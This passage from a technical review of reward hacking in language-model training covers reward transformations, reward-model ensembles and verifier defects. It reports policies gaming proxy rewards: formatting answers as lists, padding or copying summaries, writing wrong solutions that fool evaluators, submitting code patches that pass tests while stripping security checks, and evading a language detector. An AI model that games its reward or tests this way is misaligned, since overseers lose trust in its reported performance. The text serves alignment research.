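For example, if correct answers have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, this happens when n is about 90. The formula is approximate and ignores how common correct answers are.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, using six reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance. The light-tailed theorem excludes this kind of dependence between error and true reward. A cap can't help, because it doesn't change which response wins. Instead, they estimate the score distributions of correct and wrong answers as scores come in, and stop sampling early. With one reward model that was particularly prone to the problem, this improved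 accuracy in cases where further sampling would have reduced it.

### The same ranking with heavier tails

Zhang and colleagues tested the opening puzzle by stretching the scores instead of capping them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and replaced each proxy score r with sign(r) · |r|^κ, where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. All four versions rank responses identically.

A group of four responses that score 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 has advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Stretching with κ at 8 changes these to −0.66, −0.65, −0.42 and 1.72, so the optimiser learns almost nothing except to imitate the top response. If the reward model has overrated that response, the other three no longer do much to offset the error.

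With stretched scores and an ordinary KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Powers of 6 to 10 are an extreme stretch, but the experiment shows that the size of the scores can matter even when their ranking stays the same.

Changing the penalty also worked. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of (p/p₀)² under the reference policy, so it rises steeply when any output becomes much more likely than before. In the earlier example, raising a one-in-a-billion chance to 1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a Rényi divergence of about 11.5. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off.

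### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from a definition of success. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The trained policy should then give each response a probability proportional to p₀(y) · P(good)^(1/β). Training with a KL penalty gives p₀(y) · exp(reward/β), so the two match if the reward is the logarithm of P(good). The Bradley-Terry formula supplies that probability, and the transformed reward is

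u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Its slope with respect to r is σ(r_ref − r). Far below the reference the slope is close to 1, so the transformation leaves differences between bad responses almost untouched. The slope is one half at the reference and shrinks towards zero above it.

Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, although a person would see little difference. Training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

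Subtracting r_ref is necessary because the arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores can differ from prompt to prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on the scores of variations on "I can't answer that". On the helpfulness task, subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

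The experiments trained a small PaLM 2 policy against reward models with 220 million parameters. Two larger models judged the results, and both favoured the policies trained on transformed rewards at every KL divergence tested. Training on raw scores also encouraged shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional, and the transformation substantially reduced both. Only one of the judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

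The transformation can affect best-of-n when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the sum of the transformed scores favours the balanced response, by a factor of about 1.8 in the odds when β is 1.

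### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages it over M reference responses from the starting policy:

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref)

The reward lies between 0 and 1, and with one reference its slope is σ(1 − σ). The two methods treat high scores almost identically but low scores very differently.

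| Lead over the reference response | Slope of the raw score | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

PAR therefore does little to discourage rare, terrible responses. Suppose 99 in 100 of a policy's responses score the same as the reference and the other scores 20 below it. To make up for that one, the rest would each have to score about 0.4 higher under the log-sigmoid, but only about 0.02 higher under PAR.

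Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network, called the critic. The table shows the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

| Reward used in training | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint during that pass |
|---|---|---|
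| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

PAR kept a good policy from deteriorating, which makes it less important to stop training at the right moment, but it did not produce a better policy than raw scores did at their best. PAR's final policy beat its "best" checkpoint because the researchers chose checkpoints on a different test, so differences of a point or so mean little. Without a cap, the policy ended up answering a request for slides about chip design with nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics". In a two-pass run, PAR maintained its win rate, unlike the min-max method.

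The log-sigmoid's poor final result conflicts with the earlier experiments. This may be partly because its reference was the 85th percentile, so it kept rewarding higher scores for longer than PAR did. The clipping rule probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running mean of the scores, since a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce hacking.

It is less clear why PAR works. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and they prove that capped rewards limit the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. But they trained with γ at 1, which makes that limit infinite. Under GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with raw scores. This fits their explanation, but GRPO also limits the influence of any one response, and in their groups of five no advantage could exceed 2.

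### Choosing where to put the cap

A cap helps only if very high scores are mostly errors. If the score of 1,000 in the opening example were accurate, policy A would be better, and the cap would make the optimiser choose the worse policy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward would give the agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

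Even when high scores are unreliable, the cap creates a flat region at the top where real improvements add almost no reward. The cap's position therefore matters much as a threshold's does. In the worked example, the logistic cap centred on 17.5 stopped the optimiser a little short of the ideal length of 5. Centring it on 10 would stop the optimiser at about 2.2, for a true reward of about 17. Centring it on 85 would send the optimiser to about 17.2, where the true reward is about −125. If the optimiser started at a length of 2.5 and could only follow the slope, the cap centred on 85 would give it almost no slope to follow, and the small length penalty would shrink the answer to zero length.

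Fu and colleagues saw something similar with the steeper curve σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the lead over the reference. This curve is nearly flat at the start and rises sharply around a lead of 3. The policy improved more slowly at first and began to exploit the reward model later in training.

Their data also suggest where a cap should go. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference matched the judge's verdicts up to about 80%, but beyond that the actual win rate fell suddenly. A prediction of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 over the reference's score, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, nearly two-thirds of its maximum. PAR therefore keeps rewarding higher scores well after they stop being reliable, and a lower cap might have worked better. Finding the point where the scores became unreliable required a stronger judge for comparison, and that point will probably differ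 for other reward models or prompts.

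## Ensembles of reward models

A cap limits how much an optimiser can gain from any one error, while an ensemble relies on other reward models to counter the error. If only one of five models overrates a response, the other four can keep the combined score down. How well they do so depends on how often the models make the same mistakes and on the combining rule, which is part of the ensemble's functional form.

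### What each combining rule lets through

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the members' scores. They used the mean, the minimum, and a penalised mean, which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean so that disagreement lowers the reward.

Other researchers take the median, or subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. The table shows how errors change the combined score of five members that otherwise agree, with λ at 0.5.

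| Combining rule | One member overrates by 10 | One member underrates by 10 | All five overrate by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +2 | −2 | +10 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Minimum | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Penalised mean | −6 | −10 | +10 |

Taking the mean shrinks one member's error but doesn't remove it, so an optimiser can still gain by exploiting a large enough error. The minimum overrates a response only if every member does, but a good response can lose because one member underrates it. A variance penalty grows with the square of the error, so small errors can still raise the score. An error of 1.25 in one member raises the penalised mean by about 0.13, while any error above 2.5 lowers it.

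In the worked example, the optimiser reached length 9 when it maximised the mean score of the line, the joined segments and the quadratic, and the true peak of 5 when it maximised their minimum. With the median it would reach 20, because the joined segments give the middle score at every length beyond 4. With the penalised mean it would stop at about 4.75.

Without the quadratic model, the mean and the minimum both lead the optimiser to a length of 20, but the penalised mean stops it at about 7.5, where the true reward is 18.75. Both remaining models are wrong about long answers, but their scores rise at different rates, so the gap between them grows with length, and so does the penalty. If the scores rose at the same rate, the gap would be constant and the optimiser would go to 20 again.

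Taking the minimum or median also requires comparable scores, but the arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores can differ between members. A member whose scores are all 100 higher will almost never supply the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

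### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five large reward models takes five times as much compute to run as one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights into a single network. For models that are linear in their weights, such as the straight lines in the worked example, the averaged network's score is exactly the mean of the individual models' scores.

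Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. *WARM* relies on the observation that models with the same pretraining stay linearly connected after fine-tuning, meaning that networks on the straight line between them also work well. Slides from Google DeepMind state the same condition. Weight averaging therefore can't combine members that differ in pretraining, although such differences are a useful source of diversity. Roger Montti reports in *Search Engine Journal* that the method does not completely remove biases in the preference data.

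### Conservative rules and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Their main ensemble had five members with 44 million parameters each, all trained on the same comparisons for 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In one version, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

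The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The gold reward never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the penalised mean. With the plain mean, it held up when labels were clean but fell when they were noisy. All three rules still ended with a gold reward well above the average single model's, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

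In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward.

With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated and others did not, which suggests that the conservative rules helped by discouraging such responses. Adding a fourth member helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

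The mislabelling was random, whereas people's biases, such as a taste for long answers, push many labels in the same direction. The random errors probably made the experiment easier for ensembles than real preference data would be.

### Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

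The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on the summaries that each model picked as the best of 64 candidates. These picks averaged 2.88 by the model's own scoring, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. The same picks averaged 2.63 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining. The apparent gain over a random summary was therefore about 11% smaller when a model with the same pretraining did the scoring, and about 24% smaller when the pretraining differed.

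The preference comparisons used to train a reward model don't determine how it scores the unusual responses that an optimiser selects, and those scores depend partly on its pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a related effect. Two reward models that share pretraining therefore tend to share some errors.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting policy. Both ensembles had five members and averaged their scores.

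| Reward model, largest size | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tunings of one pretrained model | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five different pretrained models | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The differences were much larger in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on the dialogue task. The larger model's average reward fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five fine-tunings, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five pretrained models.

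In these experiments, the choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although the conservative rules did slightly better for the smallest models on summaries. This may explain the apparent conflict with Coste and colleagues, whose ensemble members were small and often trained on noisy labels. They also searched over up to 12,500 candidates instead of 64.

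### Exploits that got past the whole ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had drifted far from the preference data. They found five, and an ensemble of five pretrained models, combined by the mean, prevented none of them:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, and the figure was the same for preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no taste for them.
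- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and a measure of copying from the post doubled too. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training magnified both preferences.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has less to get wrong.

The paper concludes that all the ensemble members gave higher scores to outputs with these features. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, since only three of the five policies trained on individual members reached the 50% level. Taking the minimum of the members' scores might have prevented the list exploit if the other two members did not reward lists, but the test used only the mean.

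Their explanation is that ensembles show too little uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way. This fits with how neural networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines. If all five members' scores keep rising with length, so do their mean, median and minimum. The penalised mean can turn downwards, but only if the members' slopes differ enough.

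### How much averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error is left after averaging. Suppose an ensemble has J members, whose errors each average zero and have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

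v = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and v shrinks towards zero as members are added. If ρ is 0.5, v never falls below 0.5σ², however many members are added. Five such members give a v of 0.6σ², the same as 1.67 independent members would, and an unlimited number would match two independent members.

An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of K candidates will favour responses with large positive errors. To bound this effect, Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any t above zero, exp(t × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all K candidates, and each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms, the largest error has an expected value of at most

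(log K)/t + tv/2

The bound is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). Apart from any constant offset in the scores for that prompt, the same bound applies to the overstatement, which is the amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality.

With 1,000 candidates, the bound for a single model is about 3.7σ. An ensemble of five members with a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.9σ, and adding more members at the same correlation cannot lower it below 2.6σ. Five independent members would lower it to 1.7σ. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, but an ensemble's advantage is small enough that a longer search can cancel it. With a million candidates, the bound for the five correlated members is 4.1σ, higher than for a single model with 1,000.

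These figures are upper limits. In simulations with normally distributed errors and up to 32 candidates, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its upper limit. Overstatement is also not always harmful, because a response with an inflated score can still be the best one available.

Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models, measuring quality with another reward model. Four members built on three families of language model were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates from one policy, expanding the ensemble from one member to four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62. They also cite a study by Guneet Kohli, who found that nine language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

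In a second audit, on 120 school mathematics problems, no combining rule clearly beat the mean. From 32 attempts at each problem, the minimum and a rule that penalised disagreement each chose a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single model for 9. Most problems had no correct attempt to choose because the policy was so weak, and the audit could therefore easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

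### Convergence to the wrong reward

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty instead of a search over K candidates. They treat the ensemble members as independent draws from one training procedure, such as runs with different seeds. As the number of members n grows, the mean score for each response approaches r̄, its average score over all possible runs. They prove that the true reward of the policy optimised against the mean score then approaches that of the policy optimised against r̄, at a rate of 1/√n.

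If r̄ equals the true reward for every response, a large ensemble gives the best possible policy under that penalty. If the procedure tends to overrate lists, r̄ overrates them too, and adding members brings the policy closer to the one that exploits lists.

In both accounts, averaging leaves the error that the members share. Each member's error is the sum of a shared part c, which is r̄ minus the true reward, and an individual part uⱼ. Averaging removes the individual parts, so the lower limit of ρσ² in Afrin and Shihab's formula is the variance of c.

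The convergence rate is little help in deciding how many members are enough, because it leaves out a constant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues can only give an upper bound for this constant, exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible size of a score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With scores between −1 and 1, the bound is about 7 when β is 1 and nearly 5 billion when β is 0.1. The true constant may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that a modest ensemble is safe under a weak penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

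### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Measuring disagreement seems a natural way to find out whether an ensemble is reliable. But with errors of the form c + uⱼ, where the parts are independent of one another, the expected variance between the members' scores is

(J − 1)/J × variance of uⱼ

The members' disagreement does not depend on c, the part of the error they share. Suppose three members score a response 7, 8 and 9. Its true quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 3, with errors of 4, 5 and 6, and the disagreement would be the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. No calculation can therefore detect a shared error from the scores alone without further assumptions about the errors.

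Members may also disagree about a response when their mean score is roughly accurate, because averaging largely cancels their individual errors. A developer who discards responses on which the members disagree may lose difficult but useful cases and keep those on which every member is confidently wrong.

An earlier negative result fits this account. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used disagreement within an ensemble to decide which responses people should compare next, and this worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

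### Designing more diverse members

Developers can make the ensemble members more different from one another. The benefit of varied pretraining supports this approach, and the formula for v shows why it should help, since reducing ρ lowers the smallest v that averaging can reach. How low ρ can go is still an open question.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked four language models from different developers, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, whether a policy's answer to a school mathematics problem was correct. They then averaged the models' log probabilities of "Yes". This is more cautious than averaging the probabilities themselves. Three probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.001 give a lower reward than four of 0.5, although their plain average is higher.

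Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the combined reward kept rising, much as it had with a single evaluator. The policy found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed. With a single evaluator, similar solutions repeated the final answer many times or used empty phrases about "the only logical conclusion". One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which kept changing during training, so the experiment did not test four fixed, separate models. But it shows that evaluators from different model families can be exploited with the same kind of text.

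Voting on answers can fail for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create diversity inside one network. They copy some of a language model's layers into eight "experts", one that is always active and seven that the network switches on for different tokens. After training on preferences, they merge the experts into a single set of weights, in which the always-active expert counts for 75%. The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

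In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, versions trained with four or six of the seven experts active at a time generally reached higher gold rewards than four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the penalised mean. They also did better than a weight average of three models. Their gold reward still declined after its peak, but stayed well above the level an ordinary reward model reached by the end of training. When the always-active expert counted for only 10%, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell.

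The experts all started as copies of the same layers, so they shared whatever errors came from pretraining. The gold reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so the comparison could not reveal errors that came from those data. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found more reward hacking when they switched from a judge trained on the same preferences to one that was not.

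Some biases are hard to remove because they accompany real quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a policy whose biased responses are also systematically better than its unbiased ones. Three reward models designed for robustness, including one made by averaging model weights, all gave the biased responses higher scores on average. Making an ensemble's members more diverse would not help here, because even an accurate reward model would tend to choose the better responses and so reinforce the bias.

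The adversarial attacks described earlier offer some evidence for ensembles, because text that fooled one leading reward model often failed to fool the others. However, those attacks searched for text on which two reward models disagreed, so they were bound to find errors that at least one other model did not share. Ensembles probably work best against errors specific to one model, and worst against broad trends that every member learned from the same text or preferences.

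### Checking against an outside measure

Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. If three reward models score a response 7, 8 and 9, and a person or an exact check shows that it is worth 3, then all three models overrated it.

Rentschler and Roberts found that a small amount of this evidence can be enough. They returned to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its instructions for some of the training problems. The policy's accuracy stayed stable through long training when they included answers for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when they included only 1%. This may have worked with so few answers because the reward is a logarithm, so a confident "No" lowers it far more than a "Yes" can raise it. They tested this only on mathematics problems with known answers.

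When no exact check is available, developers often use a stronger model as the outside measure, but if that model underrates a response, every member of the ensemble appears to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise of variance τ² in the outside measure adds τ² to the apparent variance of the ensemble's mean error and leaves disagreement between members unchanged, so it looks like a shared error. Their estimate that four real members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones may therefore be too low.

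Two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. Afrin and Shihab calculate each member's error against each measure, then take the covariance between the two sets of results. The noise cancels because each measure's errors appear in only one set. In simulations, the estimate was within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625.

Real measures gave less favourable results. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on those prompts. Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify a limit on the ensemble's error for mathematics, where they could check answers exactly. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

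## Does the form determine the exploit?

The strong claim that a reward model's form determines the exploit rests on three premises:

1. Reward models fitted to the same data agree on those data and differ elsewhere.
2. The form of a reward model fixes how it differs.
3. An optimiser moves to the highest proxy reward it can reach.

If all three are true, knowing the form is enough to predict the kind of exploit. The worked example fits this argument well. Given the same four answers, the optimiser went to the threshold under the step and to the longest answer allowed under the straight line, as anyone who knew the two forms could have predicted. But the example had accurate scores, reward models with only a few adjustable numbers, and an optimiser that could try every length, and real training rarely has any of these.

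### Errors that every form inherits

Suppose the people who scored the four answers liked length for its own sake and gave 5 extra points per unit of it. Their scores are then 14, 26, 36 and 44 instead of 9, 16, 21 and 24. The quadratic, which recovered the true reward exactly from the accurate scores, becomes 15x − x². It sends the optimiser to a length of about 7.5, where the true reward is about 18.75, compared with 25 at length 5. The line and the joined segments still send the optimiser to a length of 20, and the jump in the step function doubles from 10 to 20. All these forms now give too much credit for length, because the error is in the data.

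Test suites contain errors of this kind. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 patches from a coding agent's training data, which its developers had filtered to keep only patches that passed the tests. When Rajan ran each patch beside the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently on a case the task description covered. A language model reviewed these differences and classified 6.9% of all the patches as wrong fixes, though no person checked its classifications. One wrong patch skipped the exact item the test checked. Another removed the security checks from a service that issues login tokens. Any score computed only from the test results would give these patches full marks, whether it used a pass mark or partial credit.

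### One form, several exploits

Two neural reward models with the same architecture and the same preference data can disagree about the responses an optimiser selects, as the experiments on ensembles showed. Pass-or-fail verifiers are much simpler, but their form doesn't determine the outcome either. In the earlier experiment with planted triggers, "python" ruined a policy, while "Certainly" only held it back. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also trained 51 more policies on the same arithmetic problems, each against a verifier that also passed any answer containing one chosen three-word phrase.

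They explain the results with a quantity called conditional advantage. To compute it, they take the policy's outputs from before training that contain the phrase, and average the advantages that a correct verifier would give those outputs. Conditional advantage is positive when the phrase tends to accompany right answers.

| Phrase that earned a pass | How often the policy used it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
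|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A correct verifier would have brought the true reward to about 0.9. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as closely associated with wrong answers as "reason step by", but it was less common, and the policy stopped using it before it could do harm. The four verifiers have the same form, so form cannot explain why one phrase was disastrous and another harmless.

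The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is no better a guide. In another experiment, the verifier accepted numbers slightly above or below the right answer. When the researchers removed the half of this range on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors but the trained policies were worse.

### What the optimiser can reach

The highest proxy reward matters only if the optimiser can find it, and this depends partly on the starting policy. The "python" trigger ruined both of the base models in the main experiments. But an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training and learned almost as if the verifier had been correct. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because this model differed from the base models in more than its extra training. Policies can also find different ways round the same rule. When the verifier marked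 every English answer wrong, one model switched to Chinese, while another inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

The KL penalty also limits how far the optimiser can move. In the worked example, changing the penalty's coefficient moved the average answer from the ideal length to a harmful one, even though the reward model remained the same straight line.

For best-of-n, reach depends on n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more optimisation leads to reward hacking. To find it, rank all the responses a policy might give by their proxy scores, and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. The percentile of the best of n responses has the density

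n · uⁿ⁻¹

which piles up near 1 as n grows. Suppose a response's true reward equals its percentile, except that the top 1% are worthless. The expected true reward is then (n/(n + 1)) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.49 for a single response, 0.81 for the best of 10 and 0.36 for the best of 100, so the hacking threshold is about 10. If the top 5% were worthless, it would be about 4.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the true reward turns at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If the average true reward at percentile u were u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, best-of-n would earn

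n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

which is 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 25 and 0.92 at n = 1,000. The result does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. In that case, a developer who sees a clear fall after a rise can stop searching, because a larger n will not help.

Their method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks each response with probability proportional to exp(λ × its score) instead of always taking the top one. In one test, they reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of responses. From about n = 50, the softer rule with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune's calculation depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy score among the responses the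 policy gives, not on the form of the reward model.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid the need for true rewards by penalising unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual ones, so they select the response with the highest value of

proxy score − λ × squared prediction error

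This pessimistic form of best-of-n rates an unfamiliar response lower than its score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when it chose from 512 candidates written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Test | Proxy score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
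| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On school mathematics, selecting by the proxy score alone had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates before results declined, so the penalty did more than prevent the decline. On the other two tests, ignoring the proxy score gave the best results. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers in the expected format. In an example from the paper, the penalty demoted an answer that was wrong and lacked the requested final line.

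Every column used the same candidates and reward model, and only the selection rule changed. However, the penalty could also be considered part of the reward's form, as it is in an ensemble that penalises disagreement. The boundary between scoring and searching is partly a matter of definition, so it is harder to attribute the result to either one alone.

### One policy trained against seven verifiers

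The most direct test of the strong claim keeps the policy and training method fixed and changes only the verifier. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task for which they could compute the true reward of every output.

In each problem, a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. The decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. The policy, Qwen3-4B, has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and which would no longer guarantee it if any one of them were missing. The exact reward is

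2PR/(P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. P, the precision, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. R, the recall, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has a precision of 0.375 and a recall of 1, so it earns about 0.55.

Each of the seven faulty verifiers has one defect. Arunkumar and colleagues audited them with test explanations whose citations they controlled. Some cited exactly the right features, some cited half of them, and some cited every feature. Others cited none, cited only irrelevant ones, or stated the wrong decision. Two numbers summarise the audit:

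- **Selection error** is how often a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Perfect ranking gives 0 and a coin toss gives 0.5.
- **The signed gap** is the verifier's score minus the true reward, averaged over the test explanations. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

| Verifier | Defect | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
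|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature's citation with this probability | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
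| Noise, 15% | As above | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | As above | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Old rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Rows with two final rewards come from two runs. Every run lasted 150 steps and began from the same policy, which had a true reward of 0.731 on 96 explanations for unfamiliar sets of rules.

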